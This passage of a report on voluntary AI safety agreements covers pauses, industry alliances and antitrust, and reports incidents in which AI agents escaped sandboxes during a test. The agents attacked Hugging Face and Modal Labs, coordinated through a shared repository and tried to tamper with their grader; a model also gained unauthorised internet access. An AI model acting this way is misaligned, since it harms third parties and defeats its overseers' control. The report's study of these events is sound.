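Competition seems to have raised the lax standard more than it lowered the strict one. The sociologist Christine Overdevest found in 2010 that SFI's rules had moved towards FSC's because retailers and campaigners kept comparing the two programmes in public. But Devin Judge-Lord, Constance McDermott and Benjamin Cashore warned in 2020 that a standard can cover more subjects without becoming much more demanding on any of them. For example, SFI lets its members' clear-cuts, where loggers remove nearly all the trees, average 120 acres, while FSC's rules for the American Pacific coast set an average of 40.

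SFI improved because buyers could tell the labels apart and some of them preferred FSC. That preference can fade. For years the US Green Building Council, whose LEED certificates help developers market offices, gave credit for FSC wood but not SFI wood, until it began to accept both in 2016. A forest owner who sells to builders now has less reason to pay for FSC's stricter label.

### When one departure causes another

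Members of an agreement often care how many others belong, because with fewer members each one gets less benefit from the agreement and loses more business to outsiders.

Suppose six firms have an agreement. Firm A will stay whatever the others do. B will stay if at least one other firm does, C if at least two others do, D if at least three do, E if at least four do, and F only if all five do. While all six belong, none wants to leave.

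If F leaves, nothing else happens, because E still has the four others it needs. But if A leaves, the agreement unravels completely.

| Latest departure | Firms left | Others that each can count on | Next to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E, F | 4 | F, which needs 5 |
| F | B, C, D, E | 3 | E, which needs 4 |
| E | B, C, D | 2 | D, which needs 3 |
| D | B, C | 1 | C, which needs 2 |
| C | B | 0 | B, which needs 1 |

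So the agreement can easily spare its least committed member, but the loss of its most committed one destroys it.

A small change in how many others one firm needs can prevent the collapse. If E needed three others instead of four, A's departure would still drive out F, but the remaining four would stay. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same kind of model in 1978 to explain why one of two nearly identical crowds riots and the other doesn't.

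Real firms also care who leaves. OpenAI would worry more if Google left an agreement than if a small start-up did. Firms have reasons to exaggerate their loyalty, so outsiders can't reliably learn their thresholds by asking.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

On 21 April 2021, 43 banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the support of the UN Environment Programme. Each promised to bring the emissions it financed to net zero by 2050, to set targets for 2030 within 18 months and to publish its progress every year. The alliance's staff reviewed the targets but couldn't fine members. Membership peaked at more than 140 banks.

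Members disagreed early on about how strict the alliance should be on fossil fuels. In 2022 several American banks threatened to leave after a UN campaign, which set minimum criteria for such alliances, took a tougher position on fossil fuels. The alliance's umbrella group responded by dropping its requirement to work with the campaign. GLS, a German ethical bank, left in 2023 because other members were still financing new fossil-fuel projects.

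| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| Late December 2024 | Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| Early January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan leave |
| Later in January | Canada's largest banks leave |
| March | Several large Japanese banks leave |
| April | Members vote to drop the requirement to match a 1.5°C limit on warming |
| July and August | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
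| 3 October 2025 | The remaining members vote to close the alliance |

Commercial pressure explains less of the departures than one might expect. High energy prices after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine made oil and gas companies attractive customers. But Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in 2024 that banks in the alliance hadn't cut lending to high-emission industries any more than other banks had. If membership barely limited a bank's lending, the bank had little to gain commercially by leaving.

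Politics fits the timing much better. Goldman Sachs left a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Texas and other Republican-led states had already restricted business with banks that they accused of boycotting oil companies. A bank could therefore lose fees from selling a state's bonds because of a political decision.

Membership also brought legal trouble. In October 2022, nineteen state attorneys general began investigating the six largest American banks over their membership, and Republicans in Congress argued that climate alliances could violate competition law. Even a bank that expected to win would have to pay lawyers and hand over documents. Leaving could quickly end some of this trouble. The Texas attorney general, for example, closed his reviews of several banks after they left.

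The order of departures suggests that political and legal pressure mattered most. All six large American banks left within five weeks, followed by Canadian banks with large American businesses. Most of the biggest banks in the European Union stayed until the end. If profits from oil lending had been the main cause, departures would probably have depended more on a bank's customers than on its country.

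It is harder to tell how much each departure encouraged the next. The election affected all the American banks at once, so they might have left together even if none cared what the others did. The British and Swiss banks look more like firms that leave once enough others have, since they waited for months and left an alliance that had already lost many of its largest members. By then, the members had weakened the main rule, but banks kept leaving, since a softer climate target didn't help those whose problem was being a member at all.

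### Why Meta refuses

Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's call for pacing. He argued that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). He wrote that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he said companies face "significant liability" for harm.

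Zuckerberg's main example was Meta's own agent, Muse, which the company delayed for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. *Zuckerberg Is Feeling Himself, Rejects Calls for Cooperation on Safety* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he later said in an interview that the delay was no sacrifice because it was right for Meta.

Zuckerberg supports outside inspection but objects to making one company's pace depend on an agreement with the others. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted a larger and more varied group of them. He also said that Meta would devote most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, and that other companies could do the same.

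Zuckerberg thinks that a developer loses customers by being careless, so it needs no agreement to be careful. But an agent that helped its user attack a hospital would satisfy that user. Liability could give developers a reason to prevent such attacks, but a court can't collect more than a company and its insurers can pay. Meta's own incentives haven't prevented accidents. Yildirim notes that Meta admitted one of its models had hacked another company's system during a security test.

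Meta's absence from a common standard would matter more if it caught up with the leaders. In October it presented Muse Wonder, a model it claims performs as well as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Antena 3's *Meta a prezentat Muse Wonder, un nou model AI*. If that is true, SAFA could begin work without one of the frontier companies.

Alexandr Wang, a senior figure at Meta, sounds more worried than Zuckerberg. In November he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. But he called for faster progress on safety and security, which a company can pursue without joining any agreement.

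### The Accord as an easier label

Meta signed the White House Accord, which suits Zuckerberg's position. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected that it had no penalties or timeline (Khanna (2026)). The signatories have since agreed to put "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

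SAFA, by contrast, would write common rules and decide which auditors were qualified. A company in the Accord can already tell customers that it has promised to hire an outside auditor and report to a committee of its board. If customers think this is as good as SAFA's approval, a developer has little reason to accept SAFA's extra demands. SAFA's founders have also signed the Accord, so they could fall back on it if SAFA became a burden.

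The Accord could also become stricter over time, as SFI did. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But SFI improved while large retailers were comparing it with FSC, and SAFA hasn't yet published any rules for customers to compare with the Accord.

### xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", ETV Bharat reports. His response did not commit xAI to anything. SpaceX then signed the Accord, but press reports don't name it among SAFA's organisers.

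Microsoft favours standards in general. It was one of the first seven companies behind the Paris call for AI safety, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, defended regulation and standards bodies in September, but neither Microsoft nor Meta publicly accepted the proposal to coordinate (Constantin, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, 2026).

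In November it started a separate effort, the AI Transparency Initiative, with more than 40 organisations including Mastercard and Volvo Cars. Microsoft (2026) explains that companies can watch what goes into and comes out of an AI model but often can't reconstruct what happened in between. The initiative aims to develop open standards for evidence of what happened, which would work with any company's models. The standards would help customers investigate a mistake, but they wouldn't cover whether a developer should release a model. The initiative could therefore exist alongside SAFA without undercutting it, unless customers confused the two.

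Amazon, like Microsoft, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum but hasn't signed the Accord. It sells both Anthropic's models and its own, so it would have to apply any rule about sales to itself as well as to a partner.

Nvidia has openly opposed a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in September that a company should pause if its product is unsafe, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). 李 reports that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private AI regulator, and that the plan stalled after Huang and Zuckerberg publicly opposed it. Nvidia sells chips to most developers, so it would probably lose sales if they agreed to train fewer or smaller models, but it would lose almost nothing from rules about reporting accidents.

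### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia helped to build a separate body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which about two dozen companies launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A week later it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members included Intel, Visa, BlackRock and Capital One, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

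On 4 August the alliance proposed guidelines called Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. An organisation could confidentially report a security incident, a misbehaving agent or a near miss. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected and point out recurring failures among its members. It would base its recommendations on those incidents instead of advice from companies selling security products. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the proposal for public comment.

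Members also contributed free software. Microsoft offered PyRIT, a kit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon offered Cedar, a language for writing rules about what a program may access. Giving these tools away costs Microsoft and Amazon little, and they may gain customers if other companies build on the tools.

The alliance's proposal doesn't require anyone to test or delay a model, so it doesn't offer an easier version of SAFA's safety tests. It is in one way more ambitious about accidents than the Frontier Model Forum, whose information-sharing agreement has no separate category for them. Many of the alliance's members use AI or defend networks, so they want to hear about accidents quickly and have few secrets about model training to protect.

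The main danger is that warnings end up in separate places. SAFA also plans rules for reporting incidents. If OpenAI reported an escaped agent to SAFA while the company it attacked reported to the alliance, each body would have only part of the information. The two could solve this by accepting the same report form and passing on each other's urgent warnings, which would take far less work than merging.

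### Four months behind

Developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are probably the hardest outsiders for a private agreement to influence. A September report from Mozilla found that their models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Epoch AI's estimate is nearly the same.

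Customers can run open-weight models on their own computers, so a rule applied through cloud providers doesn't reach every customer. Users can also remove the models' safeguards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of controlling models in use and concludes that further training can remove a model's built-in controls, although controls on outside platforms may still work. Tom's Hardware reports that many "abliterated" models, which no longer refuse harmful requests, are already available for download.

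The four-month lag could mean that restraint by the leaders soon becomes pointless. If they stopped completely while others carried on, open-weight models would catch up in about four months. The leaders would have lost customers, and anyone could then use equally capable models with fewer safeguards.

A slowdown would last longer than a complete stop. If the leaders worked at half speed, the followers would gain only half a month on them each month and would need eight months to catch up. The followers would take longer still if some of their progress came from copying the leaders. Let L be the lag in months, s the leaders' speed as a fraction of normal, and c the share of the followers' progress that comes from copying. The followers then catch up after this many months:

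L / [(1 − s)(1 − c)]

| Leaders' speed | Months to catch up with no copying | Months if half the progress comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 | 8 |
| Half of normal | 8 | 16 |
| Three-quarters of normal | 16 | 32 |

The true value of c is unknown. The formula also assumes that copying slows as soon as the leaders do, but followers could keep learning from existing models for a while, so the figures in the last column are probably too generous.

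A more hopeful reading of the lag is that it gives the leaders several months to act, and that most of the risk arises in their own laboratories, where new abilities usually appear first. If testers found that a new model could break into hospital computers, they could warn software makers, who would have about four months to fix the flaws before a free model could exploit them. That would be worthwhile even if no Chinese company joined the agreement. The leaders may have more time than the lag suggests, because it is measured between published models and they can study their own models before release.

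The right reading depends on the danger. If the worry is that developers will lose control of the most capable systems, the few companies that build those systems matter most, and their restraint helps even when others ignore it. Against criminal misuse, restraint only delays the danger, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare. The four-month gap is an average, so open-weight models could be much closer to the leading models on a particular dangerous skill.

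Some Chinese developers may also be careful about safety. ByteDance, for example, has set up a team to study the risks of increasingly capable AI, Tom's Hardware reports. In the leakage formula, a more careful outsider means a lower r, so the leaders can lose more business to outsiders before their restraint does more harm than good.

### Do common standards protect the leaders?

Some critics think the leading companies want common standards partly to hold back competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let the companies "form a safety cartel". He believes many of their fears are genuine, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect them from cheaper rivals. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the two companies called for pacing just as Chinese open-weight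 models were undercutting them. 李 reports concern within the industry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave open-weight developers with little say over its standards.

A rule can have this effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but it would have been about half of its revenue in all of 2023. Anthropic, which now proposes such a rule, might not have survived one then.

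Defenders can reply that a rule that benefits a company may also be good for the public. Tom's Hardware similarly argues that open-weight models carry real risks, even though American companies have commercial reasons to criticise them. Suleyman called the industry's new interest in safety responsible rather than self-interested, although he runs one of the large companies.

A better reply is to exempt small developers, as SAFA's planned capability threshold could do. But the exemption leaves more outsiders to take business from members, who will complain about unfair competition if SAFA sets the threshold high. If SAFA lowers it, newcomers will complain about being shut out.

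SAFA could borrow two ideas from FSC for easing this conflict. FSC's voting rules stop large timber companies from writing the standard alone, and owners of small forests can share a certificate and the cost of audits. SAFA could give smaller developers, customers and safety researchers enough votes to block a rule that mainly protects its founders, and let start-ups share an auditor.

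## Agreements to slow development

A company that agrees to slow down has to hold back a working model, or delay building one, while customers wait for it, whereas a company that agrees to test its models can sell them as soon as they pass. People use "pause" for three different versions of a promise to slow down.

A company can pause regardless of what its rivals do, promise to stop if the others stop, or join other companies in accepting a limit, for example on how much computing power any of them may use to train a model.

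Two developers who each promise to stop development if the other does can both keep their promises without ever stopping. For the promises to have any effect, the developers need a date on which both will stop and a way for each to see that the other has stopped.

### What someone would have to check

| What the company limits | What would reveal a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | The model goes on sale | Everyone |
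| Computing power | Number of chips, hours of use and electricity bills | The company, its cloud provider or a visiting inspector |
| Training runs | Records of what the chips were doing | The company, or an inspector with access to its systems |
| Internal use of a new model | Logs of who used the model and for what | The company, or an inspector who can read the logs |

An inspector can estimate how much computation a training run used from the number of chips and how long they ran, without knowing anything about the model's design. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But developers also use their chips to answer customers' questions, so the inspector would have to find out which chips were training a model.

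A fixed cap on computing power also restricts companies less over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a company under the cap could achieve after 16 months what would have required four times the computing power at the start.

Internal use of unreleased models is the hardest to check, and it may matter most. If a company used an unreleased model to build the next one, rivals might not notice until the next one came out, and cheating is more profitable the longer it goes undetected. Evaluators embedded in the company could detect this sooner if the company let them read its records.

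### Escape clauses

Several developers have promised to stop or hold back in certain circumstances, but most of these promises either leave the decision to the company or let it relax its rules if rivals don't match them.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that is close to building human-level general AI. The charter gives an example of when this would apply: the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it doesn't appear to have ever said that one does.

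Anthropic made a more practical promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of danger and the safeguards each one required. If its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new ones. The company wanted to require its own researchers to solve safety problems before building larger models.

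The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same danger level without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

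OpenAI added its own escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote less specifically in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

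In the testing game, a developer earned only 1 if it kept the rule while its rival broke it. An escape clause makes a company less afraid to join an agreement because it can leave in time to avoid that outcome. But if five of six developers have such a clause, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. They may also act on suspicion alone, since each judges for itself what its rivals are doing. A safer clause would let an outside body decide whether a rival had broken the rule, and would restore the old safeguards once the rival complied.

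### The Hugging Face incident

In June 2026, before the summer's accidents, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or stop it for a while. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The next month, OpenAI ran about 1,200 AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Most ran an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to stay in sealed environments called sandboxes, but they escaped, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm considers this the first confirmed case of a leading developer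 losing control of one of its models during testing.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the agents had begun to communicate through a software repository that their sandboxes shared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, apparently to score higher on the test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training.

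The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody. It mattered to the debate because the agents had worked together and OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack anyone.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count.

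The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, because companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing these tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

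In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company and said it expected the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". This wording left OpenAI free to decide when that point had come.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time had come to slow AI development, for two reasons. First, companies were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he said this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

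His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that they comply.

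The second step is the joint limit. Holland & Knight describe how it might work. If a model could break into software at a certain rate, its developer would have to show that the model was well aligned before developing it further or releasing it. Developers could also agree to limit the computing power they used, the kinds of training they ran, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support to be legal.

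He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spend it on safety.

Amodei preferred regulation because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also insisted that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States and its allies.

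### The replies

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman agreed and said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). Mark Zuckerberg rejected it three days later, arguing that companies already had enough reason to be careful.

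Elon Musk's agreement had a large gap. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. A company that followed Musk's version could still use its best model to build a better one, the process that worries Amodei most.

Some critics doubted that companies would accept the cost of slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. However, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that OpenAI said it was putting off its own listing that year while it continued its safety work. Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because bank supervisors can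 rely on government penalties.

Companies then adopted parts of the plan that didn't require them to slow down together. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and the White House Accord included outside audits. By early December no group of frontier developers had announced a joint limit on training, computing power or release dates.

### A waiting period

Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. One would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, during which staff may still use the model for safety and security research, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026).

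The cost depends on how much the new model speeds up research. While a company waits, its researchers carry on with the old model. If the new one would make them *a* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

w(1 − 1/a)

| How much the new model speeds up research | Days lost in a 14-day wait | In a 60-day wait | In a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
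| 10 times | 13 | 54 | 81 |

METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic produced four new generations of models a year and each contributed equally, each would speed up research by a factor of about 1.2. Anthropic's voluntary wait would then set it back about two days per generation.

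That means a company loses little by waiting now, but it would lose much more if self-improvement became rapid, which is when the wait would matter most. A 90-day wait would also limit a company to using one generation to build the next about four times a year, compared with 26 times for a 14-day wait.

Checking compliance would be difficult. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, which it allows during the wait, and what counts as capabilities work. An engineer who uses the model to find out why training keeps failing might be doing both.

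### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before their models crossed each new threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

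OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of N pieces the probability p, its perplexity is

p^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity is hard to use as a common measure because it depends on how each company splits up text. Suppose two companies' models both give a passage the probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. If one company splits the passage into 200 pieces, its model's perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into 100, its model's perplexity is 16, although the models predict the passage equally well. The companies could solve this by calculating perplexity per character on the same secret texts, but they would need someone they all trusted to run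 the test.

Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without appearing to approach the limit. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

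OpenAI said it wanted common rules because it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and because pausing in September had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). It also promised to publish its perplexity figures over time. Outsiders can't verify the figures, but the promise gives rivals something to match.

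### What companies stopped in 2026

| Dates | What stopped | How long | Released by rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models before release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Grok 4.6 from Musk's company (12 August) |
| Summer, announced 31 August | Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Probably Grok 4.6 |
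| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| November to January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Not yet clear |

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the several ways out they found (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had also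 found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in an earlier review but had not verified the company's repairs.

Anthropic says it delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities, to improve the new model's alignment and its protection against theft. It says no incident caused the delay, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

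Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it. Google didn't appear to slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the length of its delay, because they had not seen the original date. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so a customer might not have noticed that anything had stopped.

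Revenue moved as one would expect if pausing were costly. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, while Anthropic's rose by about $10 billion in October alone. Neither company publishes weekly user numbers, so nobody can match changes in them to the pauses.

These figures can't show that the pause caused the difference. OpenAI's sales had just surged after the launch of GPT-6, customers disliked GPT-6.2, and Anthropic had a new model on sale. News of the escaped agents might have put off some customers even if OpenAI had kept training. A pause can also free chips to serve customers, which would raise revenue for a while.

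The effect of an 11-day pause on revenue would be too small to see. If it delayed a model that would have raised OpenAI's $50 billion annual revenue by 10%, the company would lose about $150 million, or 1.5% of its third-quarter revenue. The loss would also come months after the pause, when the delayed model went on sale.

Share prices are no better as evidence. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but they were also about to join MSCI's global indexes, so index funds had to buy them.

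The pauses show that developers will sometimes stop alone for a few weeks, even when no written rule requires it. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. In each case, though, the company chose when to stop and when to start again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training more powerful models entirely.

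Amodei still considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain how the company would recognise that point. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects only to stopping alone, which an agreement could address, or to stopping at all.

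### When biologists stopped

Biologists jointly paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that bacteria carrying the new DNA might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other involved DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals.

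No laboratory appears to have broken the moratorium in the roughly seven months it lasted, although it had no inspectors or fines. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Scientists continued to put off the most dangerous experiments.

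The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976. Scientists who broke the rules could lose its funding, so the voluntary pause soon led to rules with a financial penalty.

The biologists' moratorium was much easier to keep than an AI pause would be. It covered a few clearly described experiments, and a biologist could work on something else in the meantime. A scientist who broke it would also have gained little, because publishing the results would have revealed the breach, but an AI company can profit from a secret training run without publishing how it made the model.

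Biologists competed for discoveries and prizes, but most worked for universities and didn't need to sell anything. In 2008, Berg said he thought the scientists had been able to speak freely because most worked in public institutions, whereas by then many worked for companies with commercial interests.

Researchers faced commercial pressure soon after Asilomar. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved version.

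### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to organise joint pauses in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work.
3. The developer or an auditor tells the other developers, and they pause related work too.
4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

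The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a law. Under any version that works, a leader that finds a danger can stop without immediately losing its lead, because its rivals stop as well. The pause covers only work related to the danger, so developers can continue their other AI work.

OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic separately paused some risky training after finding incidents of its own. But the companies had not agreed on which work to stop or what standard to meet before restarting it, and Musk's company released a new model in August.

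Alaga and Schuett were especially concerned about competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to limit what they produced. Lawfare similarly argues that a coordinated pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

False alarms could also make the scheme hard to sustain. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a serious danger. The chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year is

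1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

Members could reduce this by having a second laboratory repeat a failed test within days, before everyone else had to stop.

A company that tests its own models also has a reason to test them leniently, because a failed test stops its own work first. A single auditor that gave everyone the same tests would make it harder for developers to choose easy ones. But the auditor would have to test models while companies were still using them internally, because a model first tested just before release may already have helped build its successor.

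## What competition law lets rivals agree

If one developer told the others to pause and they all did, rivals would be agreeing to produce less, as a price cartel does. Competition law has to distinguish agreements that make products safer from those that reduce supply, and some AI agreements would do both.

### Two tests in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The ban also covers only agreements. A company that pauses training on its own doesn't break section 1, and neither does a rival that also pauses, as long as there is no understanding between them.

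Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without asking what effect they had. Examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and simply agreeing to produce less. They judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", which has three steps:

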